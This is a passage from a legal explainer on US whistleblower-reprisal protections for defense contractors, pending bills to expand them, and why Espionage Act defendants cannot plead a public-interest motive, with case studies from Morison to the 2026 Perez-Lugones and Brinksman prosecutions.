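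The exclusion's wording could affect even an engineer who has never worked on an intelligence contract. Suppose the company sells the targeting software to the Army under one contract and to the Defense Intelligence Agency under another, and the engineer works only on the Army contract. Because the company is also an intelligence contractor, its lawyers can argue that the exclusion applies if they can show that the engineer's report "relates to an activity" of the intelligence agency. The engineer can reduce this risk by confining the report to the Army's tests and use of the software.

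In 2018 Congress partly filled the gap by extending the analyst's protections (50 U.S.C. 3234 for jobs and 3341(j) for clearances) to employees of intelligence contractors. An engineer fired by the company can therefore complain to the contracting agency's inspector general and then seek the same outside review as the analyst.

The 2018 extension is much weaker than the ordinary contractor law because it leaves enforcement to the executive branch, so the engineer cannot take the case to a jury after 210 days of inaction. But it expressly prohibits agencies from taking away a clearance in reprisal, while the ordinary contractor statutes do not mention clearances.

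### When the customer asks the company to remove someone

Contractors' employees often work in government buildings beside government staff. An official who wants to punish one of them cannot fire that person but can ask the company to do it. The company has a reason to agree because it wants to keep the government as a customer.

The statutes prohibit companies from taking reprisals even at an official's request, unless the request was a "nondiscretionary directive", meaning an instruction that left the company no choice, and the official had the authority to give it.

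In March 2026 the DoD inspector general substantiated a complaint of this kind. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC, Crane, Indiana* (2026) concerned a technician who calibrated measuring instruments at a Navy laboratory. In March 2023 a colleague complained that a government official there had pressed a contractor to hire the official's "buddy". The Navy investigated, and on May 4 the technician testified that he had heard the official swear at the colleague and tell him to look for another job. He also said the new employee was unqualified.

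The official suspected both men. When investigators interviewed him on May 22, he guessed that one of them had reported him and added, "They like to stir up trouble." Goldbelt took over the contract that summer and kept the existing staff. On July 26 the official emailed the company asking it to remove both men, and it fired them the next day.

During a 2022 audit, the technician failed to wear proper safety glasses, which led to a shutdown of the work area. He also admitted looking up new colleagues online and talking about what he found, and two witnesses criticized the quality of his work. Under the military burden of proof, the official might have had a reasonable chance of showing that he would have sought the technician's removal anyway.

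Under the contractor statute, the official had to show it by clear and convincing evidence, and he could not. The technician's testimony had helped substantiate a complaint that led to the official losing what his supervisor called his "dream job". The official had bypassed the contracting staff who were supposed to handle such problems. Neither he nor Goldbelt's managers could identify a request to remove anyone except the two men he regarded as troublemakers.

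Goldbelt's responsibility was harder to judge because the investigators concluded that its managers probably did not know about the technician's testimony. The investigators held the company responsible under the "cat's paw" theory, which applies when someone with a retaliatory motive gets an unsuspecting decision-maker to punish the whistleblower. Goldbelt admitted that the official's request was the key factor in the firing.

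The contractor also could not rely on the exception for directives. Its general counsel told investigators that the official "wasn't telling us we had to do it". Only the contracting officer, who can legally bind the government, could change the contract, and the man who sent the email did not hold that position.

Goldbelt raised three objections:

- **The subject of the testimony:** it argued that the rules on harassment and hiring were unrelated to its calibration contract. It cited *Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services* (2023), in which a federal appeals court required a connection to the contract's purpose or to the services provided. The investigators replied that hiring an unqualified calibration employee affected those services.
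- **The official's motive:** it said it knew of no case that applied the cat's paw theory when the hostile person worked for the customer rather than the employer. The investigators answered that the theory does not require both people to belong to the same organization.
- **The authority to remove employees:** it said the contract allowed the government to remove someone for safety reasons. The investigators answered that the official had made a request, not given a binding directive.

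The objection about motive is the most serious. The investigators cited no case like this one, and a court might hesitate to blame a company for a motive it did not know about. But Congress expressly prohibited reprisals that a company carries out at an official's request. If ignorance of the motive were always a defense, an official could get around that rule by not explaining why he wanted someone removed.

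Although the official had the motive for the reprisal, DoD OIG recommended that the Secretary of the Navy order the company, Goldbelt, to correct it, pay the technician damages including lost wages, and cover his legal costs. It also recommended that the Navy consider disciplining the official.

The case also ran past the statute's limit of 360 days. The technician complained on November 3, 2023, and the final report came 867 days later. Unless he agreed to an extension, he could have sued from the end of May 2024 without waiting for the report. Read literally, the statute would then have given him until the end of May 2026 to sue, only about ten weeks after the report. An employee who waits for the inspector general's report can therefore lose the right to sue.

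The engineer in the targeting example would be in a weaker position if the program official who waived the failed test had persuaded the contracting officer to sign a binding order taking the engineer off the contract. If the order was within the contracting officer's authority, the company would have a defense, and the agency head could only consider disciplining the government officials. The engineer could prove reprisal and still have nobody to collect damages from.

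### The bills to close the gap

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would remove the exception for directives. The Senate passed it as S. 874 on April 29, 2026, and passed a nearly identical bill, S. 4631, on May 21.

The second bill, S. 4631, is probably meant to correct a numbering mistake in the first, S. 874. In December 2024 Congress inserted a paragraph into the remedies section of the defense statute, which moved the rule on burdens of proof to paragraph 7 and the ban on waiving rights to paragraph 8. S. 874 would strengthen the ban on waivers but replaces paragraph 7, apparently because it follows the old numbering (Congressional Record, 2026). It would therefore have deleted the burden of proof that decided the Goldbelt case. S. 4631 replaces paragraph 8 instead (Congressional Record).

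S. 4631 would make several changes to both contractor statutes:

- No executive branch official would have the authority to request a reprisal, so a company could no longer defend one as a binding directive.
- An agency head could propose discipline for an official who made such a request.
- Employees would have protection when they refuse an order that would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation related to a contract.
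- The statutes would expressly cover former employees who made their disclosure before they left.
- Companies could not use arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep employees out of court.
- The exclusion for intelligence work would disappear.

Both bills would protect the engineer for refusing an illegal order, which the MWPA does not do for the sergeant. But this protection may be narrower than the sponsor of S. 874, Senator Gary Peters, described. He told the Senate that the bill would protect employees who refuse an action "that they believe is illegal". The text of both bills covers an order that "would require" a violation, and uses the words "reasonably believes" only for disclosures. An engineer who refuses to certify the software but is wrong about the law might therefore lose. Reporting the order as well as refusing it would be safer.

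The ban on requests would also put a contractor that receives a removal order in a difficult position, because it may not know whether the official is worried about safety or wants revenge. It may lose the customer if it refuses and may have to pay damages if it complies. That risk gives companies a reason to ask for a written explanation, which Goldbelt's managers could have done before firing two people within a day.

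Ending the intelligence exclusion would be the largest change for people who do classified work, because an engineer on an intelligence contract could then take a reprisal case to a jury. The bill does not specify how the court would handle classified evidence, and it keeps the rule that the contractor statutes create no new right to disclose classified information.

The House has not accepted this change. It received S. 874 on May 4, and CongressDocket (2026) listed the bill as held there without further action. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026) announced that the House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on July 20. That version does not cover intelligence contractors, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

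On November 30 the House took up S. 4631 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the bill appeared to pass by voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision. Grothman had himself moved to pass the bill, so his objection was probably a routine way to get a recorded vote rather than a sign of opposition.

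There was no report of that vote by early December. If the House passes the Senate's text unchanged, the bill can go to the President. If the House changes the text, for example to restore the intelligence exclusion, the Senate must agree. National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) described Congress as in a three-week final session. If both chambers do not pass the same text before this Congress ends, the bill will expire and its supporters will have to start again in January.

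### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act offers another legal option if the company defrauded the government. It makes a company liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. If the company altered the software's test results and billed the Army for a product that had supposedly passed, the engineer could sue on the government's behalf. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and a successful whistleblower usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

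The act also lets an employee who suffers reprisal for trying to stop such fraud sue the employer in federal court without first complaining to an inspector general. The employee has three years to file and can recover double the lost wages. The act does not exclude intelligence contractors, so it may be the only way for an engineer on an intelligence contract to put a reprisal case before a jury.

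But supplying dangerous software is not necessarily fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a false statement must be material, meaning it matters to the government's decision to pay. If the government pays in full despite knowing that a company has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. In the targeting example, a program official knew about the failed test and waived it. The engineer would have a much better case if the company had hidden the failure from the official or misled him about its seriousness.

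The engineer must file the complaint under seal, which keeps it from the public for at least 60 days, and give the government a written account of the evidence. A sealed court file is not secure enough for classified information, so the engineer's lawyer should arrange with the Justice Department to deliver it separately.

Even if the engineer does this correctly, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court when its release would harm national security. A judge may dismiss the fraud case if neither side can litigate it fairly without that evidence. The Justice Department can also ask the court to dismiss the case over the engineer's objection. The reprisal claim has a better chance of surviving if the engineer can prove it with unclassified evidence, such as emails about the firing, without revealing how the software failed.

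## Why can a leaker not plead the public interest under the Espionage Act?

An engineer who leaks a report of failed software tests to a newspaper can face up to ten years in prison, and the engineer's lawyer could not argue for acquittal on the ground that the public needed to know the software was dangerous. Congress defined the crime by what the defendant knew and did, so judges treat the reason for the leak as irrelevant to guilt, although no section of the Espionage Act expressly forbids the argument.

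### What prosecutors have to prove

The Espionage Act dates from June 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War. In press-leak cases, prosecutors rely mainly on subsections (d) and (e) of 18 U.S.C. 793, titled *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*.

**National defense information.** The material must relate "to the national defense", a phrase the act does not define. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read it broadly enough to include the armed forces and related preparations for war. Later courts narrowed it. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), the Fourth Circuit approved jury instructions that required proof that the government had closely held the information and that its disclosure could damage the United States or be useful to an enemy. The test report would easily qualify, because an enemy that knew which objects fool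 the software could exploit the weakness, and a more serious fault would make this element easier to prove.

Subsection (d) applies to people who possess the information lawfully, and subsection (e) to people who do not. Congress separated the two in 1950. The analyst, who may read the report at work, falls under (d), while the developer's employee, who might receive it by mistake, falls under (e).

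The difference also affects people who keep documents without showing them to anyone. A lawful holder commits a crime by willfully refusing to return a document on demand, but an unauthorized holder can commit one even if nobody asks for the document back. An engineer who takes the report home to stop someone from destroying it no longer has authorized possession of it, and prosecutors could charge the engineer just for keeping it.

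**The leaker must willfully disclose the information to someone not entitled to receive it.** The judge in *Morison* told the jury that a person acts willfully by acting voluntarily and intending to do something the law forbids. An engineer who attaches the wrong file to an email does not act willfully, though subsection (f) separately punishes some losses through gross negligence. An attempt to disclose is enough, so the newspaper does not have to publish anything. The act does not say who is "entitled", and the court in *Morison* looked to the government's classification rules. Reporters normally lack both the clearance and the official need to know that those rules require.

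The Espionage Act sets an extra condition for leaks of "information", which courts have distinguished from documents and other physical items. The person must have had "reason to believe" that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecutors must prove this if an engineer only describes a fault by telephone, but not if the engineer hands over a report on it. The condition concerns how someone could use the information, not how the engineer hoped someone would use it. An engineer who wants to save civilian lives may still have reason to believe that an enemy could benefit.

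### Section 798 and the role of classification

A second provision in the same chapter of the U.S. Code, 18 U.S.C. 798, protects secrets about codes and intercepted communications (*Espionage and Censorship*, 2018). Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly and willfully published classified information of this kind or disclosed it to an unauthorized person. When the charge is simply disclosure or publication, they need not prove that it could cause harm. If the targeting software located objects partly from intercepted radio signals, an analyst who explained this to a reporter could violate both sections. Section 798 allows disclosure to a congressional committee that lawfully demands the information.

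Section 798 expressly requires classified information. Section 793 does not mention classification, mostly because Presidents built the modern classification system by executive order after the Espionage Act was passed in 1917. A Secret stamp is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that a document concerns the national defense. A defendant may argue that the agency classified something harmless, or that the government had already made the same facts public.

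A defendant may thus dispute the potential harm of a leak but may not argue that its benefits outweigh that harm. If the test report could help an enemy even slightly, that would support a conviction, and the defendant could not argue in defense that the report could also save hundreds of civilians.

Each count under either section carries up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both. Conspiring to violate section 793 carries the same penalty. Section 794, which covers passing defense information to a foreign government, allows a life sentence and in some cases death. It also requires intent or reason to believe that the information will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

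### How courts separated intent from motive

In criminal law, intent is what a person means to do, and motive is the reason for doing it. For example, an engineer might intend to give a secret report to a reporter, and the motive might be to stop a dangerous weapon, punish a manager or earn money.

The text of section 793 gives courts a reason to ignore motive. Subsections (a) and (b), on gathering defense information, apply only to someone who acts to obtain that information and intends, or has reason to believe, that it will be used to harm the United States or benefit a foreign nation. Congress left that requirement out of subsections (d) and (e), so a court that required a purpose to harm the country under them would be changing the crime Congress defined.

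Daniel Ellsberg stood trial in Los Angeles in 1973. He was a defense analyst who had given newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He later recounted that when his lawyer asked him why he had copied the study, the prosecution objected and the judge did not let him answer. The judge dismissed the case that May because of government misconduct, including a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The trial showed how a judge might treat a leaker's motive, but no appeals court ruled on the question in his case.

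Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, sent three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. He argued that Congress had aimed the Espionage Act at spies, not at people who inform the press. In *Morison*, the Fourth Circuit rejected that argument because the act covers "whoever" discloses protected material to anyone not entitled to receive it. Morison had been seeking a job with the publisher, but the court's reasoning would apply equally to someone who acted entirely from conscience. The Fourth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Virginia and Maryland, where a large share of intelligence employees work.

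In 2006 T. S. Ellis III, a trial judge in Virginia, seemed to offer a way around *Morison*. Prosecutors had charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two lobbyists for a pro-Israel organization, with conspiring to pass on defense information that officials had told them. Ellis read the "reason to believe" clause as requiring bad faith, meaning an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign government. That reading would have made a defendant's purpose central, at least for spoken information. The Fourth Circuit questioned it in 2009 while deciding another issue in the case, and prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later.

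Another judge in the same court, Leonie Brinkema, refused in 2012 to extend the bad-faith requirement to John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had disclosed information to journalists. She held that prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to injure the country, only that he had reason to believe the information could do so. Unlike the two lobbyists, Kiriakou had been a government employee with training in handling secrets.

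Kiriakou then pleaded guilty under another law to identifying a covert agent and accepted a 30-month sentence, and prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act counts. The Federation of American Scientists observed that by forgoing a trial he lost the chance to persuade a jury that his motives were benign. After Brinkema's ruling, that chance was probably small. If all four people in the targeting example had received official access to secrets, their legal position would be closer to Kiriakou's than to the lobbyists'. The developer's uncleared employee could argue more strongly for Ellis's reading, but only about spoken information, and no appeals court has endorsed that reading.

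### How judges exclude motive before trial

Before trial, prosecutors ask the judge to exclude evidence and argument about a defendant's good motives, on the ground that only relevant evidence is admissible. Motive is irrelevant to guilt if it is neither an element of the crime nor part of a recognized defense.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 reinforces the bar on a public-interest defense. A defendant who wants to use classified evidence must notify the government in advance, and the judge decides in a closed hearing whether it is relevant. For example, a defendant might want to show jurors secret records of strikes on the wrong buildings. If those records would prove only that the leak served the public, the judge can keep them out.

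A defendant might instead plead necessity, the claim that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater harm. But necessity normally requires an imminent danger and no reasonable legal alternative. Prosecutors can argue that the defendant could have gone to the inspector general or the intelligence committees, even if the defendant had good reason to expect that neither would act.

A judge can still admit evidence of motive for another purpose. At Chelsea Manning's court-martial, the judge excluded most motive evidence from the decision on guilt but allowed some of it as evidence of whether Manning knew that an enemy would receive the information.

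### Why most defendants plead guilty

According to The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution*, most Espionage Act cases end in plea agreements. The evidence is often hard to contest, because agencies record who opened, printed or copied a file. If the defendant made the disclosure and the judge excludes evidence of the reason for it, the defense may have little to dispute at trial except whether the material concerned the national defense.

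The federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory, also give defendants a reason to plead guilty. The starting range for a first offender convicted at trial in a case involving Top Secret information is about seven to nine years. A guilty plea usually lowers it to five and a quarter to six and a half years.

Time in jail before trial also puts pressure on defendants to plead guilty. Judges have often accepted the argument that defendants remember secrets and might reveal them if released. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who leaked documents about a planned Israeli strike on Iran, stayed in custody after his arrest in November 2024. He asked for a speedy trial, but The Dissenter reports that the judge accepted the government's claim that the case was too complex. According to the Justice Department, he pleaded guilty to two counts. A judge sentenced him to 37 months in June 2025.

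The government also has reason to avoid trials, which can force it to reveal secrets. The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses* describes the case of a former National Security Agency official who faced up to 35 years in prison. A judge ruled that Drake could not defend himself unless the government revealed details about a telecommunications target. The government withdrew the evidence instead, and in June 2011 Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. Secrecy can therefore help a defendant, but only if the secret evidence is relevant to a charge, and few defendants can know in advance whether the government will withdraw it.

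### Manning, Winner and Hale

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010, along with video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. A court-martial can try a service member for violating civilian federal law, and in 2013 a military judge convicted Manning of six Espionage Act counts and other offenses. The judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama shortened the sentence in 2017, and she left prison after about seven years in custody.

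The sergeant who operates the targeting software could face the same kind of trial if she gave its secret error records to a newspaper.

Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked one Top Secret report on Russian attempts to hack an American supplier of voting software and local election officials. Prosecutors charged her with one count, and she pleaded guilty in June 2018 after more than a year in jail. The Intercept (2018), which had received the report, wrote that nobody could blame her for taking the deal. The publication had an obvious interest in the case, but its account of her position fits the law, because she risked ten years at trial and could not use the report's importance to voters as a defense. A judge sentenced her to 63 months, the bottom of the usual guideline range after a plea.

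Daniel Hale's case is the closest precedent for someone who wants to expose secret targeting technology. He worked in drone operations in the Air Force, and later for a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The documents he gave a reporter described how officials selected people for drone strikes. According to one document, nearly 90 percent of the people killed in airstrikes during five months of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets.

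Prosecutors charged Hale in 2019 with five counts, including one under section 798. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021), a legal organization for journalists, reports that 11 of the documents bore Secret or Top Secret markings. Days before his trial was due to begin, Hale pleaded guilty to one count of retaining and transmitting defense information. In July 2021 Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

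At his sentencing hearing, Hale said he had acted out of guilt over his part in killing people. Judge O'Grady replied that he was punishing Hale for taking the documents, not for speaking out, and that Hale could have been a whistleblower without them. O'Grady was right on the law, since Hale could have criticized drone warfare without disclosing secrets. But the figures were in the documents, and officials could have dismissed the same claim from a former analyst with no proof.

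The engineer would face the same difficulty. It might be lawful to say publicly that the software is unreliable, but the test results that prove it are secret. The engineer could not use the danger to the public as a defense, just as Hale could not cite the number of people the strikes had killed by mistake.

Motive does count at sentencing, when a federal judge must consider the circumstances of the crime and the defendant's history. Defense lawyers can then argue that the defendant acted from conscience, benefited the public, feels remorse, or tried and failed to use official channels. Prosecutors can respond that the damage was serious. The judge decides how much weight to give each argument.

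| Defendant | What the defendant disclosed | How the case ended | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Morison | Satellite photographs of a Soviet ship | Jury conviction, 1985 | 2 years |
| Chelsea Manning | Military and diplomatic documents | Court-martial, 2013 | 35 years, later shortened |
| Terry Albury, FBI agent | Internal FBI documents | Plea, 2018 | 4 years |
| Reality Winner | One report on Russian hacking | Plea, 2018 | 63 months |
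| Henry Frese, Defense Intelligence Agency analyst | Intelligence on foreign weapons | Plea, 2020 | 30 months |
| Daniel Hale | Documents on drone strikes | Plea, 2021 | 45 months |
| Asif Rahman | Documents on an Israeli strike plan | Plea, 2025 | 37 months |

It is hard to tell from these prison terms how much a good motive helps a defendant. Hale disclosed more documents than Winner and received a shorter term, but they appeared before different judges, and only Winner had agreed on a sentence with prosecutors. Frese, who had leaked partly to help a journalist he was dating, received a shorter term than either.

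### The Washington Post case

Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Navy veteran with a Top Secret clearance, worked in Maryland as a systems administrator for a Pentagon contractor. FBI agents arrested him on January 8, 2026, on a charge of keeping classified information. On January 22 a grand jury indicted him on that charge and on five counts of sending classified information to a reporter (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*). He allegedly began leaking in October 2025, and prosecutors later said the disclosures concerned current military movements related to Venezuela.

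He faces up to ten years in prison on each count, although the Justice Department notes that sentences are typically below the maximum. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026) identifies him as apparently the first person charged with a press leak in Trump's second term. Prosecutors charged eight people in such cases during Trump's first term.

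On January 14, between the arrest and the indictment, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of the *Post* reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone, two laptops, a watch, a recorder and a portable hard drive. The court had rejected two drafts of the search warrant. The version it approved was limited to records from or about Perez-Lugones since October 1, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises*. The devices held far more than that, because Natanson had almost 1,200 confidential sources. She told the court that her sources went silent after the search.

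emptywheel's *In Indictment of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, DOJ Proves It Didn’t Need to Search* (2026) argued that prosecutors did not need her devices because they already had images of him sending her classified documents. Attorney General Pam Bondi had made such searches easier in April 2025, when she reversed a policy that protected journalists' records in leak investigations. She said at the time that officials would use these measures only as a last resort, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026).

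On February 24 Magistrate Judge William Porter ruled that the court, rather than the Justice Department, would search the devices. He criticized prosecutors for applying for the warrant without mentioning the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which limits searches for journalists' materials. District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the ruling on May 4. The government could still appeal further, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Second judge maintains DOJ can’t search data seized from Post reporter* (2026).

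As of early May, Perez-Lugones had pleaded not guilty, and a judge had ordered him released until trial under home detention, with no internet-connected devices, according to AlterNet's *Navy veteran accused of leaking classified info released by judge* (2026). Neither Natanson nor the *Post* faced criminal charges.

Prosecutors have said that Perez-Lugones told investigators he was angry about "recent government activity". At the hearing on his release, a prosecutor described the alleged leaks as an attempt to "get back at the administration". Prosecutors can use a hostile motive to argue that a defendant is dangerous and, at trial, to help show who leaked and that the act was deliberate. But the defense has no right to ask for an acquittal on the ground that the defendant's motive was good.

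### A second contractor, in October

On October 23, 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor who had worked for the CIA. The Justice Department accused him in *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) of leaking to someone who repeatedly posted classified information online. The alleged recipient was his girlfriend, Aida Chavez, who publishes a newsletter.

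An FBI affidavit relied on database logs, badge records, phone records and emails. According to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (2026), the affidavit also quoted a fundraising article in which the journalist said she had published reporting based on classified assessments that "the public deserves to know about". That statement might have helped Brinksman if the law allowed a public-interest defense, but under current law it helps the government connect the articles to classified material.

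Porter ordered Brinksman's release on October 27, and Trenga upheld the order the next day. The government had argued that Brinksman might sell secrets he remembered, but Porter pressed it for factual evidence. In *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*, Gosztola (2026) reports that Brinksman must wear a location monitor and avoid Chavez, who is identified in the release order as a "co-conspirator". That label is not a criminal charge, but it matters because conspiracy under section 793 can apply to the person who receives a leak as well as the source.

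### Why a whistleblower statute does not help

None of the four people in the targeting example is permitted to disclose the information to journalists, even after a complaint fails. If an inspector general ignores the analyst's complaint for a year, the analyst still has no right to give the secret report to the press.

These whistleblower laws also mostly restrain employers, whereas prosecutors enforce the Espionage Act. Even a disclosure to a permitted recipient may not be protected if it is made in the wrong way, which is why the DNI's general counsel could threaten the lawyer in the Gabbard case over a proposed meeting with lawmakers.

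A prosecutor can decline to bring a case, and a President can grant clemency, as Obama did for Manning, but a potential leaker can't rely on either beforehand. Some lawmakers have proposed a public-interest defense, but Congress has not enacted one.

### Prepublication review

Many people who have had access to secrets have signed agreements that require them to submit books, articles and speeches about their experience to their agency for prepublication review. The review lets the agency remove classified information before anyone without a clearance reads the text. The duty to submit often continues after the person leaves government.

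The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. Although the government did not claim in the lawsuit that the book contained classified information, the Supreme Court held that he had broken his agreement and had to give the government his profits.

The agency may not remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit allowed the government to enforce a CIA officer's secrecy agreement but not to suppress information that was unclassified or that officials had already made public. An author can ask a court to review a refusal, but judges usually defer to the agency on whether disclosure would cause harm, and a dispute can last long enough to make a warning useless.

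Prepublication review lets the analyst speak publicly with less risk of prosecution, but it is a poor way to report an urgent danger. The agency learns in advance what the analyst plans to say, and its approval does not bar a supervisor from retaliating. Submitting a manuscript also does not replace a complaint to an inspector general, who can investigate the software.

### If the information is unclassified

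If the sergeant tells a reporter only that her unit has complained about unreliable software, and that fact is unclassified, the Espionage Act would normally not apply. Section 793 could in theory cover unclassified defense information that the government holds closely, but prosecutors usually bring press-leak cases over classified material.

Export controls may also cover technical data about a weapon, even if it is unclassified, and giving it to a foreign reporter without a license can be a crime. The engineer should therefore be more careful with the software's design than with a general statement that it failed a test. Some facts are harmless separately but classified in combination. If a reporter already knows the unit, the sensor and the date of a failure, one more detail from the sergeant could reveal the weakness.

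Contact with a reporter can also draw attention to what a source has at home. Drake maintained that he had given a reporter only unclassified information. Prosecutors charged him with keeping classified documents, not with sending them to her.

Someone who speaks lawfully to the press may still have no protection from reprisal. The 1989 civilian act can protect such a conversation, but it does not cover the sergeant, the analyst or the engineer. The First Amendment separately gives government employees some protection when they speak as citizens. If the engineer were fired for talking to a reporter, he could lose the right to a jury trial over the firing, even if he revealed nothing secret and committed no crime.

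## Should the law allow a public-interest defense?

A public-interest defense would let an engineer who leaked the results of failed software tests tell a jury how dangerous the software was and ask for an acquittal on that ground. Congress could create such a defense by amending the Espionage Act, but neither chamber has passed a bill to do so.

### Why a leaker might deserve a defense

Official channels sometimes depend on the people a complaint accuses. In the Gabbard case, the whistleblower could not lawfully brief the intelligence committees without directions from Gabbard. In *The Public Interest Defense*, a post for a Northwestern University law journal, Thoelecke (2026) argues that internal mechanisms do not work when the chain of command is complicit.

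Secrecy can also hide lawbreaking. The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law. But showing that they broke this rule would not by itself acquit a leaker, because section 793 does not require the information to be classified.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. An internal complaint would probably have failed, because a secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved the program and the intelligence committees knew about it. Two years later, a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorized the program. The court relied only on the statute, although Thoelecke describes the ruling as constitutional. Snowden still faces Espionage Act charges and has said he would return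 for trial if he could argue that he acted in the public interest.

Supporters also say that a jury that never hears the reason for a leak cannot tell a spy from a person exposing a crime. This is somewhat overstated, since section 794 separately punishes people who pass secrets to a foreign government. Under section 793, however, a person who leaks to get a job and one who leaks to expose a crime are guilty of the same offense. Daniel Ellsberg said in 2022 that no whistleblower charged under the Espionage Act since his own prosecution "has had, or could have, a fair trial", according to The Dissenter's *Reintroduced Espionage Act Reform Bill Honors Daniel Ellsberg*. A judge can consider a good motive at sentencing, but only after the defendant has been convicted of a felony.

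A public-interest defense would reduce the risk of prison, which is a large part of what deters people from leaking. This weakens Thoelecke's argument, which expects few people to abuse a defense because leaking to the press pays little and leakers can lose their careers and freedom. Sincere people can also be wrong about what is safe to reveal.

### Objections and replies

An employee usually sees only part of the harm a leak could do. The engineer knows how the software failed, but may not know which units depend on it this month or whether an enemy is already looking for objects that fool it. Thoelecke replies that leakers should have to defend their decision before a jury. A better reply is that officials also have incomplete information, and may prefer not to look closely at their own mistakes. Even so, the engineer would be risking other people's lives, which is a good reason to limit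 the defense to leakers who disclose no more than necessary.

A jury that finds a disclosure unjustified cannot undo it. But current law also punishes leakers only afterwards, so the disagreement is about deterrence, specifically how many more harmful leaks a public-interest defense would encourage and how many abuses it would expose. There is no good measurement of either. Secrecy can also cause permanent harm, for example if software keeps misidentifying people while officials ignore the warnings.

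The objection about trials is harder to answer. A judge can now exclude secret records that would show only that a leak benefited the public. If that benefit became a defense, the engineer could ask for strike records and legal advice to prove it, and prosecutors might have to reveal secrets or drop the case, as they largely did with Thomas Drake. A real spy could raise the defense just to gain that leverage. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge replace a secret document with a summary, and Congress could also require defendants to first show some evidence in a closed hearing. These measures would help, but a jury cannot weigh a leak's harm against its benefit if the summaries omit most of the evidence for each.

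Opponents also argue that whistleblowers can use lawful channels instead. If inspectors general investigate promptly and protect the people who come to them, a defense would mostly excuse leakers who had not tried those channels. If complaints stall or the people who make them are punished, the objection is much weaker. Both this objection and the claim that channels fail therefore depend on evidence about how complaints turn out. The argument about juries applies either way, because even with excellent channels a defendant could still go to trial without being allowed to explain the leak. Better channels would also have helped little with the phone records, since the people in charge of oversight had already approved the program.

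### What H.R. 7930 would change

The broadest current proposal is H.R. 7930, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it with six cosponsors on March 12, 2026. The bill combines a specific-intent requirement, a right to testify about purpose, and an affirmative defense.

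A **specific intent** requirement would make prosecutors in the usual press-leak case prove that the defendant meant to injure the United States or to advantage a foreign nation. Currently, they need only prove that the defendant had reason to believe the information could be used that way. The change would protect the engineer, but it would also make it hard to convict people with no public purpose, such as Samuel Morison, who wanted a job, and Henry Frese, who wanted to help a journalist he was dating.

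**Testimony.** Defendants could tell the jury why they acted. If this were the only change, the judge could still instruct the jury that a good motive is not a defense.

To use the affirmative defense, the defendant would have to have acted "for the purpose of disclosing to the public" one of the listed problems. These include a violation of any law, including international law, and much the same kinds of serious mismanagement, waste, abuse and public danger that the whistleblower statutes cover. The engineer could therefore rely on the danger without showing that the waiver was illegal.

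Those statutes also protect someone whose reasonable belief turns out to be wrong, but the bill does not mention belief. A court might acquit anyone who sincerely meant to expose a violation, or it might require that a violation actually occurred. The words "to the public" are also a problem, because an analyst who improperly took a secret report to one senator would have to rely on the intent requirement instead of the defense.

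A public-interest defense would overlap with the intent requirement, since someone who acts only to inform the public does not intend to harm the country. The defense would matter most if an analyst leaked an unlawful strike plan to save civilians abroad, because prosecutors could argue that the analyst intended to help a foreign nation.

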